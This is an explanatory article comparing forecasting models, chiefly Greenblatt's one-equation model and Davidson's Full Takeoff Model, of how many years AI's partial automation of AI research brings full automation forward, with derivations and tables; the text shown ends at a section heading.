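# How many years partial automation of AI research brings forward full automation: estimates from six models

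## What the number measures and how to calculate it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their own systems to write code, help run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next generation. People choose the research directions and do the tasks the systems still get wrong. If the systems' help makes AI improve faster, more capable systems arrive sooner and speed up the research further. AI that can do all of the research would then appear earlier than if humans had done the research alone. Since 2023, forecasters have built several quantitative models of this feedback loop, and a reader can use each one to calculate how many years earlier full automation would arrive.

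Partial automation here means that AI does some of the tasks in AI research and people do the rest. Each model forecasts the date of full automation, but its definition varies by model. In some it means AI that can replace a company's programmers, and in others it means AI that can do all the cognitive work in the economy.

### Effective compute

Most of the models measure progress in effective compute. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train or run an AI system, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). Training with more compute generally yields a more capable system. Better algorithms have the same effect because they reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, so effective compute counts them as additional compute. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, reports in *GATE* (2025) that the raw compute needed to match a fixed benchmark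 score has halved roughly every 9 to 16 months.

Effective compute puts chips and algorithms on one scale. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes it as a product:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. If algorithms become ten times as efficient and the physical computation in the largest run also grows tenfold, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. Davidson defines the effective compute gap as the distance between the level of effective compute at which AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the higher level at which it can do all of them.

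The measure is crude. Epoch AI concedes that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension and omits the supply and quality of data.

### The inputs, and the one that AI raises

The main inputs to AI research are compute and researchers' time, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Training compute is used to build the systems and raises effective compute directly. Experiment compute is used to test ideas beforehand and, together with research labour, produces better algorithms.

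Thomas Kwa sets out a compact version of the relation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), borrowing its form from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

rate of change of S = R × S^(1−β), with R = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ

S is the efficiency of algorithms, R research output, L human labour, C compute, and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how fast further improvements become harder to find.

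AI's help enters the calculation through f, the share of tasks AI does. Suppose AI does half of the tasks, fast enough that nobody waits for it. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour and effective labour doubles, since 1/(1−0.5) = 2. If AI does 90% of tasks, effective labour rises tenfold. Research output rises much less than labour does, because compute has not changed and α is well below one. With α at 0.25, a value inside Kwa's range, doubling labour raises output by only about 19%.

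Research has diminishing returns for two reasons. Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Economists call this stepping on toes, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it a separate parameter. Ideas also become harder to find once a field has used up the easy ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this effect is strong in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required an ever larger research effort.

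Nobody has settled how far extra labour can make up for scarce experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of one model. In their baseline, labour substitutes well for compute. In the version that accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest systems, the two are strong complements, so more labour achieves little without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, which they call contestable. In any model with that assumption, AI labour cannot speed up algorithmic progress, so partial automation brings full automation forward by zero years.

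Making researchers more productive speeds up algorithmic progress by a smaller percentage, and overall AI progress by a smaller one still. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an illustration in which AI makes many researchers 50% more productive, but compute bottlenecks limit the speed-up in algorithmic progress to 15%. Jurkovic also assumes that algorithms account for half of overall AI progress, which would make overall progress about 7% or 8% faster. The calculation below uses only this last figure, the progress speed-up.

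### From a speed-up to a number of years

The number of years pulled forward is the difference between the dates of full automation in two runs of the same model. In the feedback-on run, AI's contribution to research speeds up later AI progress. The feedback-off run removes or freezes that contribution and keeps everything else the same. If the feedback-off run reached full automation in 2040 and the feedback-on run in 2036, the difference would be four years.

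In the simplest case there is no need to run anything. Measure the distance to full automation in years of progress, where one unit is what AI gains in a calendar year at today's unaccelerated pace, and call the number of remaining units Y. Let s(y) be the progress speed-up once y of those units are done. It depends on y because how much AI helps depends on how capable it has become, whatever the date. (Lifland and Jurkovic use almost the same unit when they express the remaining gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate.) Without AI's help a small step dy takes dy years. With it, the step takes dy/s(y). Add up the savings over all the steps:

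years pulled forward = ∫ from 0 to Y of (1 − 1/s(y)) dy

If Y = 10 and the speed-up is a constant 2, each unit takes half a year, all ten take five years, and the formula gives 10 × (1 − 1/2) = 5 years saved. A constant speed-up of 4 saves 7.5 years, and one of 10 saves 9. The total saved is always less than Y because 1/s(y) stays above zero however large s(y) becomes, so each unit saves less than the one year it would have taken.

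The number of years saved depends much more on when AI starts to speed up research than on how large the speed-up eventually gets. If AI leaves the pace unchanged for nine of the ten units and then makes the last one go ten times as fast, it saves 0.9 years. A speed-up of only 1.25 times that lasts through all ten units saves two years. Even a very large speed-up just before the end barely changes the date, because little time is left to save.

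### Where the formula fails

The formula gives the wrong answer if s(y) measures the immediate effect of extra research effort and that effect wears off. Dividing Kwa's equation by efficiency, S, gives efficiency's percentage growth rate, R/S^β. If research effort, R, doubles permanently, the growth rate doubles at once. But S then rises faster than it would have, which raises S^β and brings the growth rate back towards its old level, though efficiency stays higher than it would have been without the extra effort.

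The error can be large. If better algorithms are the only source of progress and research effort already doubles every two years, a permanent extra doubling means the field always has the effort it would otherwise have had two years later, so its lead can never exceed two years. The formula with s fixed at 2 gives five years when Y is 10 and fifty when Y is 100. The speedup can also fade quickly. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where experiment compute is the research input and grows at its recent rate, growth returns to its steady rate with a half-life on the order of months.

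AI's help grows as the systems improve rather than arriving in a single jump, and progress stays faster for as long as research effort keeps rising further above its old path. A model still has to include the drag, which the AI 2027 timelines model did not. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the same developers, acknowledges that the earlier model implicitly let a lasting doubling of research effort permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The formula still works if s(y) is defined as the actual pace of progress, drag included, but finding that pace requires solving the full model first.

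The formula also fails because it assumes that, without AI's help, research would progress at the same pace every year. That pace depends on how fast compute and the research workforce grow, and few forecasters expect either to keep growing at today's rate. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while growth in human labour falls from 100% a year to 10%. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they estimate that AI will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the current trend would imply.

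A slowdown of this kind increases the number of years that AI's help saves. In the earlier example, where Y = 10 and s = 2, research with AI's help finishes all ten units in year five. If the underlying pace halves after five calendar years, research without that help still has five units left when the slowdown begins. Those take another ten years, so full automation comes in year fifteen. AI's help therefore brings it forward by ten years, twice what the formula gives. If the pace fell to a quarter, the gain would be twenty years, which exceeds the ceiling of Y. If a surge in spending instead doubled the underlying pace after year five, the gain would shrink to two and a half years.

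In such cases only the definition is safe. Run the model with the feedback on, run it again with the feedback off, and subtract.

### Three meanings of "off"

Published models differ in what they remove in the feedback-off run. One option is to remove all AI help, including the coding assistants researchers already use. Another is to freeze that help at today's level, which isolates the effect of further improvement. Suppose AI already makes overall progress 10% faster. Progress that takes ten years at today's pace would then take eleven without AI, so removing the help gives an estimate one year larger than freezing it.

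That difference has probably grown. Jurkovic guessed in April 2025 that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Kwa starts from a higher level of help, with AI doing between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, which multiplies effective labour by 1.33 to 2. Y and s(y) have to be measured against the same reference pace, whichever one the modeller chooses. If that pace assumes AI help stays frozen at its starting level, s starts at exactly 1.

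A broader switch-off also removes AI's effect on economic output and investment. AI that does useful work outside the laboratory makes the economy grow faster, and a richer economy can pay for more chips and research. In Davidson's model, if AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training runs also grows 4 percentage points faster. *GATE* similarly puts part of the extra output back into AI. Kwa deliberately leaves this effect out, and the AI Futures Model also lacks it, so the broader switch-off has no additional effect in those models.

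One case is still borderline, since investors may put money into AI because its demonstrations impress them, before it has contributed anything to output. Davidson's estimate without automation includes that investment. He describes it as the path progress would take if "no one ever actually deployed the AIs in the real world". A stricter run without automation would also exclude that investment, and would show slower progress.

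### Two other quantities

The number of years pulled forward is different from the time between partial and full automation, which Davidson calls takeoff speed and measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The years pulled forward can increase even as takeoff gets slower. If 20% automation requires less effective compute but full automation requires the same amount, AI starts to help earlier, so full automation comes sooner and the years pulled forward increase. But the time from 20% to 100% gets longer, because the 20% date moves earlier by more than the 100% date does.

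The speed of progress after full automation is also a separate question, because it cannot change the date of full automation. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) separates the transition to AI-driven progress from whether progress then keeps accelerating, how fast it eventually gets and where it levels off. Davidson and Houlden study this later period in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. There, the outcome depends on the initial jump in speed, the returns to further software research and the distance to physical limits.

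AI can also bring full automation forward without runaway growth. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up with human labour, training compute and every other outside input held fixed. This requires a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency to raise the absolute rate of improvement by more than 1%, once all the feedback loops are counted. AI can fall well short of that and still save years, as long as it makes progress somewhat faster than it would otherwise have been.

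The number includes only the acceleration that happens before full automation, so it depends on how full automation is defined. The faster progress that follows once AI can replace programmers counts if full automation means AI that can do all AI research, but not if it means AI that can replace programmers.

### The six models

- Ryan Greenblatt's model (2025) is a single differential equation in which the progress speed-up rises exponentially with progress, from a guess about the present to a guess about AI that outperforms human programmers.
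- Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) joins three production functions, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as goods and services, hardware research and software research, and follows them until AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.
- Epoch AI's GATE (2025) places AI development inside a model of the whole economy, where an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital.
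- With the AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025), Lifland and Jurkovic forecast a "superhuman coder", which far outperforms a company's programmers in speed and number, by extending benchmark trends and then shortening the remaining time to allow for AI's help.
- Its successor from the AI Futures Project, the AI Futures Model (December 2025), adds experiment compute and diminishing returns, and has as its first milestone an "automated coder" able to replace a company's whole coding staff.
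- Kwa's model at METR (February 2026) cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight and asks when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development.

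## Greenblatt's one-equation model (2025): about a year and a half

Ryan Greenblatt published the simplest of the six models in 2025 on the blog of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He was responding to an argument that full automation will come very early because AI systems will soon complete engineering tasks that take a person a full working day, and these systems will make AI progress several times faster. Greenblatt accepts that such systems may come soon but doubts that they will speed up progress that much.

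### AIs that can do eight-hour tasks

The post concerns what Greenblatt calls 8-hour AIs. These succeed about half the time at reasonably self-contained research engineering tasks inside an AI company that are shorter than eight hours. A task counts as shorter than eight hours if a fifth of the company's research engineers could finish it in that time.

To estimate when they will arrive, Greenblatt uses the time horizons METR measures on its own tasks. Real work is probably harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length, so he treats a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks as equivalent to eight hours of real work. If the horizon doubles every 170 days, it reaches 16 hours about 1.3 years after the post, around the end of 2026. The doubling time is uncertain. A few weeks earlier, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025 and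 210 days over the longer record. With those doubling times, the wait would be about 1.0 and 1.6 years, respectively.

Greenblatt thinks 8-hour AIs could hardly make engineers more than four times as fast, and guesses the true figure is about two. This reasoning relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If AI did three quarters of an engineer's work instantly but the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only four times as fast.

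### From faster engineering to faster progress

A doubling of engineering speed makes AI progress only about 20% faster in this model, because the gain shrinks at three points.

Engineering is only part of research labour. Greenblatt assumes that making engineers X times as fast is worth as much as making all research staff X^0.7 times as fast. Labour is in turn only one input to research, since researchers also need experiment compute, so he raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.6. Finally, better algorithms and software account for only part of AI progress, and the rest comes mainly from larger training runs, which faster engineers do not enlarge. Greenblatt's central guess for the software share is 55%, with 65% as a generous upper figure. With the generous figure, the last step is:

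progress speed-up = 0.65 × research speed-up + 0.35

| Engineering speed-up | Equivalent labour speed-up | Research speed-up | Progress speed-up, 65% share | Progress speed-up, 55% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.14x | 1.08x | 1.05x | 1.04x |
| 2x | 1.62x | 1.34x | 1.22x | 1.19x |
| 4x | 2.64x | 1.79x | 1.51x | 1.43x |

Greenblatt rounds the results for 2x and 4x engineering to 1.2x and 1.5x and considers both somewhat generous. His central estimate for 8-hour AIs, once engineers have adapted to them, is 1.15x. He gives a 15% chance that they more than double the pace of progress.

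He later revised the conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. The revised version starts from a speed-up of every employee in every activity, including meetings and thinking. It uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour and attributes two thirds of overall progress to software. A fourfold speed-up of all labour then makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. This is higher than the 2025 post's 1.5x mainly because the new figure covers all staff. The older constants would give between 1.7x and 1.85x for the same speed-up.

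The labour exponent matters more. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values the same fourfold speed-up would make progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. Forecasters also disagree about how large a labour speed-up it takes to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt estimates about 5.3x, while Anthropic's statement implied something nearer 40x, if its "productivity uplift" means the same thing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets roughly 4x to 9x from a similar formula, and about 10x after allowing for diminishing returns.

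### The equation

The conversion gives the progress speed-up at one level of capability. To get a date, Greenblatt needs the speed-up at every level between the present and the superhuman coder, the milestone of the AI 2027 model. This is also the one-equation model's version of full automation, although such a system might still leave people to choose research directions. He draws a curve between a guess about each end:

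dY/dt = 1 + 0.05 × 52^(Y/5)

Here t is calendar time in years, and Y is progress since the start, measured by how many years it would have taken without AI's help. The left-hand side is therefore the progress speed-up.

The 5 is the assumed number of years of unaccelerated progress until the superhuman coder. The 0.05 comes from the first row of the table, where Greenblatt guesses, generously, that AI already makes engineers 1.2 times as fast, which makes overall progress 5% faster. He takes from AI 2027 the figure that a superhuman coder makes AI research five times as fast. With a 65% software share, overall progress is then 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 = 3.6 times the normal pace, so AI adds 2.6. The 52 is the ratio 2.6/0.05, the factor by which AI's addition to the pace grows between now and the superhuman coder. The equation gives a pace of 1.05 when Y is 0 and 3.6 when Y is 5.

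The equation has an exact solution. Put all the terms in Y on one side:

dt = dY / (1 + 0.05 × 52^(Y/5))

Now let k = ln(52)/5, which is about 0.79, so that 52^(Y/5) becomes e^(kY). The fraction splits into two parts that are easy to integrate:

1 / (1 + 0.05e^(kY)) = 1 − 0.05e^(kY) / (1 + 0.05e^(kY))

The 1 integrates to Y. In the remaining fraction the numerator is the derivative of the denominator divided by k, so its integral is the logarithm of the denominator divided by k. With t and Y both starting at zero,

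t = Y − (1/k) × ln((1 + 0.05e^(kY)) / 1.05)

The subtracted term is the time saved. At the superhuman coder the expression in the inner brackets equals 3.6, so, with Y now the whole distance,

years pulled forward = Y × ln(3.6/1.05) / ln(52) ≈ 0.31 × Y

For Y = 5, this is 1.56 years, so the superhuman coder arrives after 3.44 years instead of five. Greenblatt reports this as around 3.5. He also made a separate, rough judgement that AI's help before the superhuman coder arrives shortens the wait by around 30%, which agrees with the equation.

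The feedback-off run here removes all of AI's help, including the 5% speedup that Greenblatt thought researchers already had. If the speedup stayed at 5%, the wait would be 5/1.05 = 4.76 years, and further improvement in AI would bring the date forward by about 1.3 years.

### Why most of the gain comes late

Greenblatt's script for the equation, *AI progress rate ode* (2025), computes the pace at several calendar dates. Rearranging the exact solution gives the same values:

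dY/dt = 1 / (1 − 52^(t/5)/21)

The speed-up is 1.15x after 1.3 years, 1.30x after 2 years, 1.5x after 2.5 years, just over 2x after 3 years and more than 4x after 3.5 years. Dividing the five years of progress into equal steps shows where the saving comes from.

| Year of progress | Speed-up at its end | Calendar months it takes | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.11x | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1.24x | 10.3 | 1.7 |
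| Third | 1.54x | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 2.18x | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Fifth | 3.60x | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The last two steps account for about 70% of the total. The amount AI adds to the pace grows about 2.2-fold with each year of progress, but it starts so small that after doubling twice it is still only 20%. By the time AI doubles the pace of progress, fewer than six months remain. A 3.6x speed-up from the first day would have saved 3.6 years, more than twice as much.

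Because of this delay, Greenblatt expected AI to greatly speed up engineering inside AI companies for roughly 1.5 to 4 years before it fully automates AI research. He predicted that during this period some people would repeatedly announce that full automation was months away, while others would conclude that research automation had already happened and changed little.

The equation cannot describe what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. Five months after that arrival, at about 3.85 years, the denominator in the rearranged solution reaches zero and the pace of progress becomes infinite. The script stops before then, at 3.6 years.

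### How much the two speed-up guesses matter

Greenblatt tried a higher speed-up at each end of the curve. If AI already makes overall progress 1.2 times as fast, the superhuman coder arrives about half a year earlier than in the main run. Raising the speed-up at the superhuman coder from 3.6x to 8x also brings it forward by about half a year. With either change alone, partial automation brings the superhuman coder forward by a little over two years in total, and with both changes, by about 2.7 years.

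The far end matters so little because few months are left to save by then. Using Greenblatt's central estimate of 55% for the software share instead of the generous 65% lowers the speed-up at both ends and reduces the saving to about 1.4 years.

The starting figure could also be too high. Greenblatt allows some chance that AI tools were slowing engineers down in 2025. If the tools made overall progress only 1% faster, the equation would imply that automation brings the superhuman coder forward by about 1.1 years. If they had no effect or slowed progress, the equation would not work, because an exponential curve cannot grow from zero or a negative number to a positive one.

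### Objections

The choice of an exponential curve is harder to defend than either guess. Greenblatt offers it as a simple way to get a sense of what might happen and gives no evidence that the speed-up follows that path. Other curves through the same two points give different answers. If the speed-up rose in a straight line from 1.05x to 3.6x as progress accumulated, AI would save about 2.6 years. If it stayed at 1.05x until the very end and then jumped, AI would save about three months. The answer also depends on the type of exponential curve. Greenblatt's multiplies only the part of the speed-up above 1x by a constant factor. If the whole speed-up were multiplied by a constant factor instead, AI would save about 2.3 years.

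There is some reason to prefer a curve that bends upward late, because people limit the gain while they still do part of every project, and that limit loosens quickly as the last human tasks disappear. Greenblatt uses the same kind of curve to check his engineering estimate. His curve runs from 1.2x to 60x over the five years and gives 1.9x for engineering after 1.3 years, close to his direct guess of 2x. He warns that this result is very sensitive to the 60x figure, which depends mostly on how fast AI systems can run.

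A commenter on the post objected to arguments from Amdahl's law in general, because the law assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas people with more resources also take on work that was impractical before (Gustafson's law). The commenter still accepted Greenblatt's use of Amdahl's law for 8-hour AIs. Greenblatt had already allowed that companies would shift towards work AI does well, but saw no strong reason to expect this to make a large difference at that level of capability. His conversion also assumes that extra engineering always helps somewhat, which makes it milder than a strict bottleneck. He considers this assumption reasonable only for moderate speed-ups, because a company that accelerated only its engineers would eventually run short of research scientists' time.

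Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's copy of the post, questioned whether AI could stay at the 8-hour level for long. If a coordinating system can split a long project into 8-hour pieces, the same AIs can do work of almost any length. The superhuman coder might then be much less than five years of progress from the 8-hour AI. But the AI may not be reliable enough for this. If it has a 50% chance of completing each of five pieces, it completes all five about 3% of the time. Repeated attempts help only if a person or a test can recognise a failed piece, and a person may still have to decide how to divide the work.

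AI might also speed up progress in a way that the conversion ignores, by generating large amounts of better training data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. The improved models could then generate still better data. Greenblatt was sceptical that this would lift progress far above its trend. Still, he gave a 15% chance to 8-hour AIs more than doubling the pace, and about 7 percentage points of that came from AI doing things other than human-like research labour, such as generating data.

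The equation also leaves out diminishing returns. If it included them, the same inputs would bring the superhuman coder forward by less than 1.56 years.

More recent evidence suggests that the assumed speed-ups were too low, although one reader of the Redwood copy complained that they were far above anything AI had achieved in software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to infer that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's equation gives 1.14x for November 2026 and does not reach 1.7x until mid-2028. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses his revised formula to argue that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, which would bring the 1.7x estimate closer to the equation's figure.

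## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023): about six years

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, calculates how much AI speeds up progress from the share of tasks that AI can do, whereas Greenblatt had to guess the speed-up at each end of the curve. The model covers chip design and the whole economy as well as AI software. It estimates that partial automation brings full automation forward by about six years, which is about four times Greenblatt's estimate.

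Full automation here arrives when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes working out why a pipe leaks but not replacing the pipe. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would profit from giving the task to AI, and could reorganise their work to do so within a year if they made it a priority. The world must also have enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing these tasks, though this condition rarely delays full automation in the model.

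### How the loop works

The model advances in small time steps. At each step, the effective compute in the largest training run determines the share of tasks AI can do. AI then does those tasks in software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. Better software and chips raise effective compute directly, while higher world output raises it by making more money available for training. The next step starts from this higher level of effective compute.

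Better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can do more kinds of task. It also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI, so more copies can work on each automated task. Better chip designs have the same two effects, but only after manufacturers produce the chips.

*Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of Davidson's study, gives a simple equation for software research that leaves out most bottlenecks:

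research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

If AI does a share f of research tasks, the growth rate of research input is (1−f) times the growth rate of the number of human researchers plus f times that of the effective compute that runs AI researchers. Davidson expects human input to grow at about 25% a year once investors take AI seriously, and effective compute at about 100%. AI's contribution, f times 100%, therefore exceeds the 25% growth in human input once f passes about 0.25. The threshold for hardware research is about the same. Bottlenecks would raise the threshold, and Davidson suggests 0.35 as a more realistic figure for software.

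Human investment also rises, and it rises as much in the feedback-off run as in the feedback-on run. The model assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI computing that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Growth in spending on hardware research rises from about 4% to 17% a year, and growth in labour for software research rises from about 20% to 25% a year.

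### How wide the effective compute gap is

In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP, and all of them after a run of 10^36. Effective FLOP are the amount of computation that would have been needed with 2020 algorithms. The effective compute gap between the two runs is therefore four orders of magnitude. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible, and there is little evidence on the question.

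The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson judged that a run 300 times larger, at about 10^27 FLOP, would still not be enough to automate 20% of tasks. If 10^36 FLOP is enough to automate all of them, the gap in training compute between 20% and full automation must be less than nine orders of magnitude.

Progress in language models suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude in effective training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 had roughly 300 times the effective training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Extrapolated scores on language benchmarks also suggest that AI will need four or five orders of magnitude more compute to master the hardest tests than the easiest. Jobs vary more than benchmarks do, which would make the gap wider.

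Comparisons of human brains suggest a much narrower gap. In the studies Davidson consulted, a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. Extrapolated far beyond the data, this implies that a tenfold larger brain would add about 110 points, enough to go from someone who could do few jobs to someone who could do nearly all of them. The gap in training compute would then be one or two orders of magnitude, depending on how training compute rises with brain size. But this reasoning treats ability as a single scale, and machines have never improved evenly across tasks. A person with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators could do this long before AI could write an essay.

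The gap may also be narrow because it is hard to automate only part of a job. If an AI can write a presentation but needs a plan in a special format, an employer may gain little until the AI can do the planning too. Most partial automation would then come shortly before full automation.

Davidson reached his estimate of four by roughly weighing these considerations. The estimate falls to two or three if 10^30 FLOP would be enough for full automation, and rises to five or six if full automation takes 10^38 FLOP or more.

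### How much automating some of the tasks helps

In Davidson's model, automating a share f of research tasks multiplies research input by at least 1/(1−f), the same factor by which effective labour rises in Kwa's equation. The increase is at this minimum when AI only keeps pace with people on each task it does.

AI can usually do better than match people, because companies can run far more copies than there were human workers. How much the extra copies help depends on how far the remaining human tasks hold everything else up. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution function, which combines the output of different tasks:

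research input = [(1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ + f × A^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is AI's output on each of its tasks, and ρ measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which means not very easily. With a negative ρ, the second term shrinks towards zero as A grows, so even unlimited AI labour leaves a ceiling of

L / (1−f)^(1−1/ρ) = L / (1−f)^3

The boost from automating a share f therefore lies between 1/(1−f) and 1/(1−f)^3.

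| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest boost | Largest boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |
| 90% | 10x | 1,000x |

The upper figures are much higher than anything in Greenblatt's equation, but they overstate what happens in the full model because they give the immediate rise in research input. Diminishing returns then reduce the effect of that rise on the pace of progress, and they act for longer when the gap is wider.

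The full model also assigns a fixed share of tasks to inputs that neither people nor AI can replace. These are machinery in hardware research and the wider economy, and computation for experiments in software research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without more machinery would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

### Seven years saved between 20% and 100% of tasks

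Davidson reports results with and without automation for one period, from AI that could automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In the best-guess scenario, this period lasts about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with automation.

In a hand calculation, effective compute in the largest training run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once that run can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. The Full Takeoff Model gives 12 years because it adds bottlenecks and complications that the hand calculation ignores. One important delay is in hardware research, where progress depends on all the research done so far. If growth in annual spending suddenly rises from 5% to 17% a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth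 rate of even 10% a year.

If both runs reach the 20% mark on the same date, partial automation brings full automation forward by seven years. The figure for the whole path could be somewhat larger, because AI also helps with research before it reaches that mark. Davidson assumes that research tasks are easier to automate than the average task, so AI might do 40% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work.

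A short calculation shows where a reduction of this size comes from. Suppose that, without AI's help, f would rise evenly from 0 to 1, and that AI's help multiplies the pace by 1/(1−f)^k. Each small step then takes (1−f)^k times as long as before, and the whole crossing takes

∫ from 0 to 1 of (1−f)^k df = 1/(k+1)

of its original time. With the smallest boost, k is 1 and the crossing is twice as fast. With the largest, k is 3 and it is four times as fast. Davidson's simulations make the stretch from 20% to 100% about 2.5 times as fast, which lies between the two.

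Davidson's own toy model uses k = 1 but starts at 20%, as the simulations do. The last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time without automation and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units with it, so automation speeds up this stretch by a factor of exactly 2.5. With k = 3 and the same starting point, the factor would be 7.8. The full model therefore behaves as if AI gave research only the smallest possible boost. Part of the agreement may be luck, but a low figure makes sense because diminishing returns and scarce equipment reduce the gain, and AI doesn't speed up the early growth in the largest run's share of the world's chips.

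With k = 1, the share of time saved equals the average share of tasks AI does along the way. Between 20% and 100% that average is 60%, and 60% of 12 years is 7.2 years. Most of the saving comes late:

| Stretch | Years without automation | Years with automation | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% of tasks | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 60% to 100% of tasks | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

Greenblatt's equation also puts most of the saving near the end. Davidson's total saving is larger mainly because his model covers progress that would take 12 years without acceleration, instead of five, and because AI already does a fifth of the tasks when the count begins.

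### The estimate of six years

Davidson's headline figure comes from a comparison with Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Bio Anchors relied partly on analogies with brains and other biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. It then extrapolated software, hardware and spending along preset paths, with no contribution from AI. At its growth rates, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 to 15 years to cross, close to the 12 years in Davidson's run without automation.

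The Full Takeoff Model gives earlier dates than Bio Anchors, and Davidson estimates how much each of the main causes contributes. Help from AI systems that fall short of full automation brings the dates forward by about six years, and faster growth in the share of world output spent on training brings them forward by about two more.

The six-year figure corresponds to the broader kind of switch-off because it includes AI's effect on world output and spending as well as on research. Davidson does not divide the total between the two, so research automation alone must account for less than six years, by an unknown amount. The six-year figure is also one year less than the time saved between 20% and 100% of tasks being automated, although it should cover a longer period. The two numbers are rounded and come from different comparisons, so the one-year difference means little.

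Davidson also gives the total difference between the two forecasts for three levels of difficulty:

| FLOP to train fully automating AI with 2020 algorithms | Effective compute gap, orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| about 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| about 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

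The last row contains an error, since 2062 and 2050 are twelve years apart.

The shifts in this table also include the effects of faster spending and of some changes that make Davidson's dates later, so none of them measures the years that partial automation alone brings forward. The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes takes a tenth of the effective compute of full automation, so the shifts would be larger if both sets of dates were for the same milestone. It is a coincidence that the middle row also shows six years.

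Other versions of the model give somewhat different central dates. The default settings on the interactive website introduced in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* gave 2040. Davidson's 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs have a median of 2043, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2045.

### A wider gap brings full automation sooner

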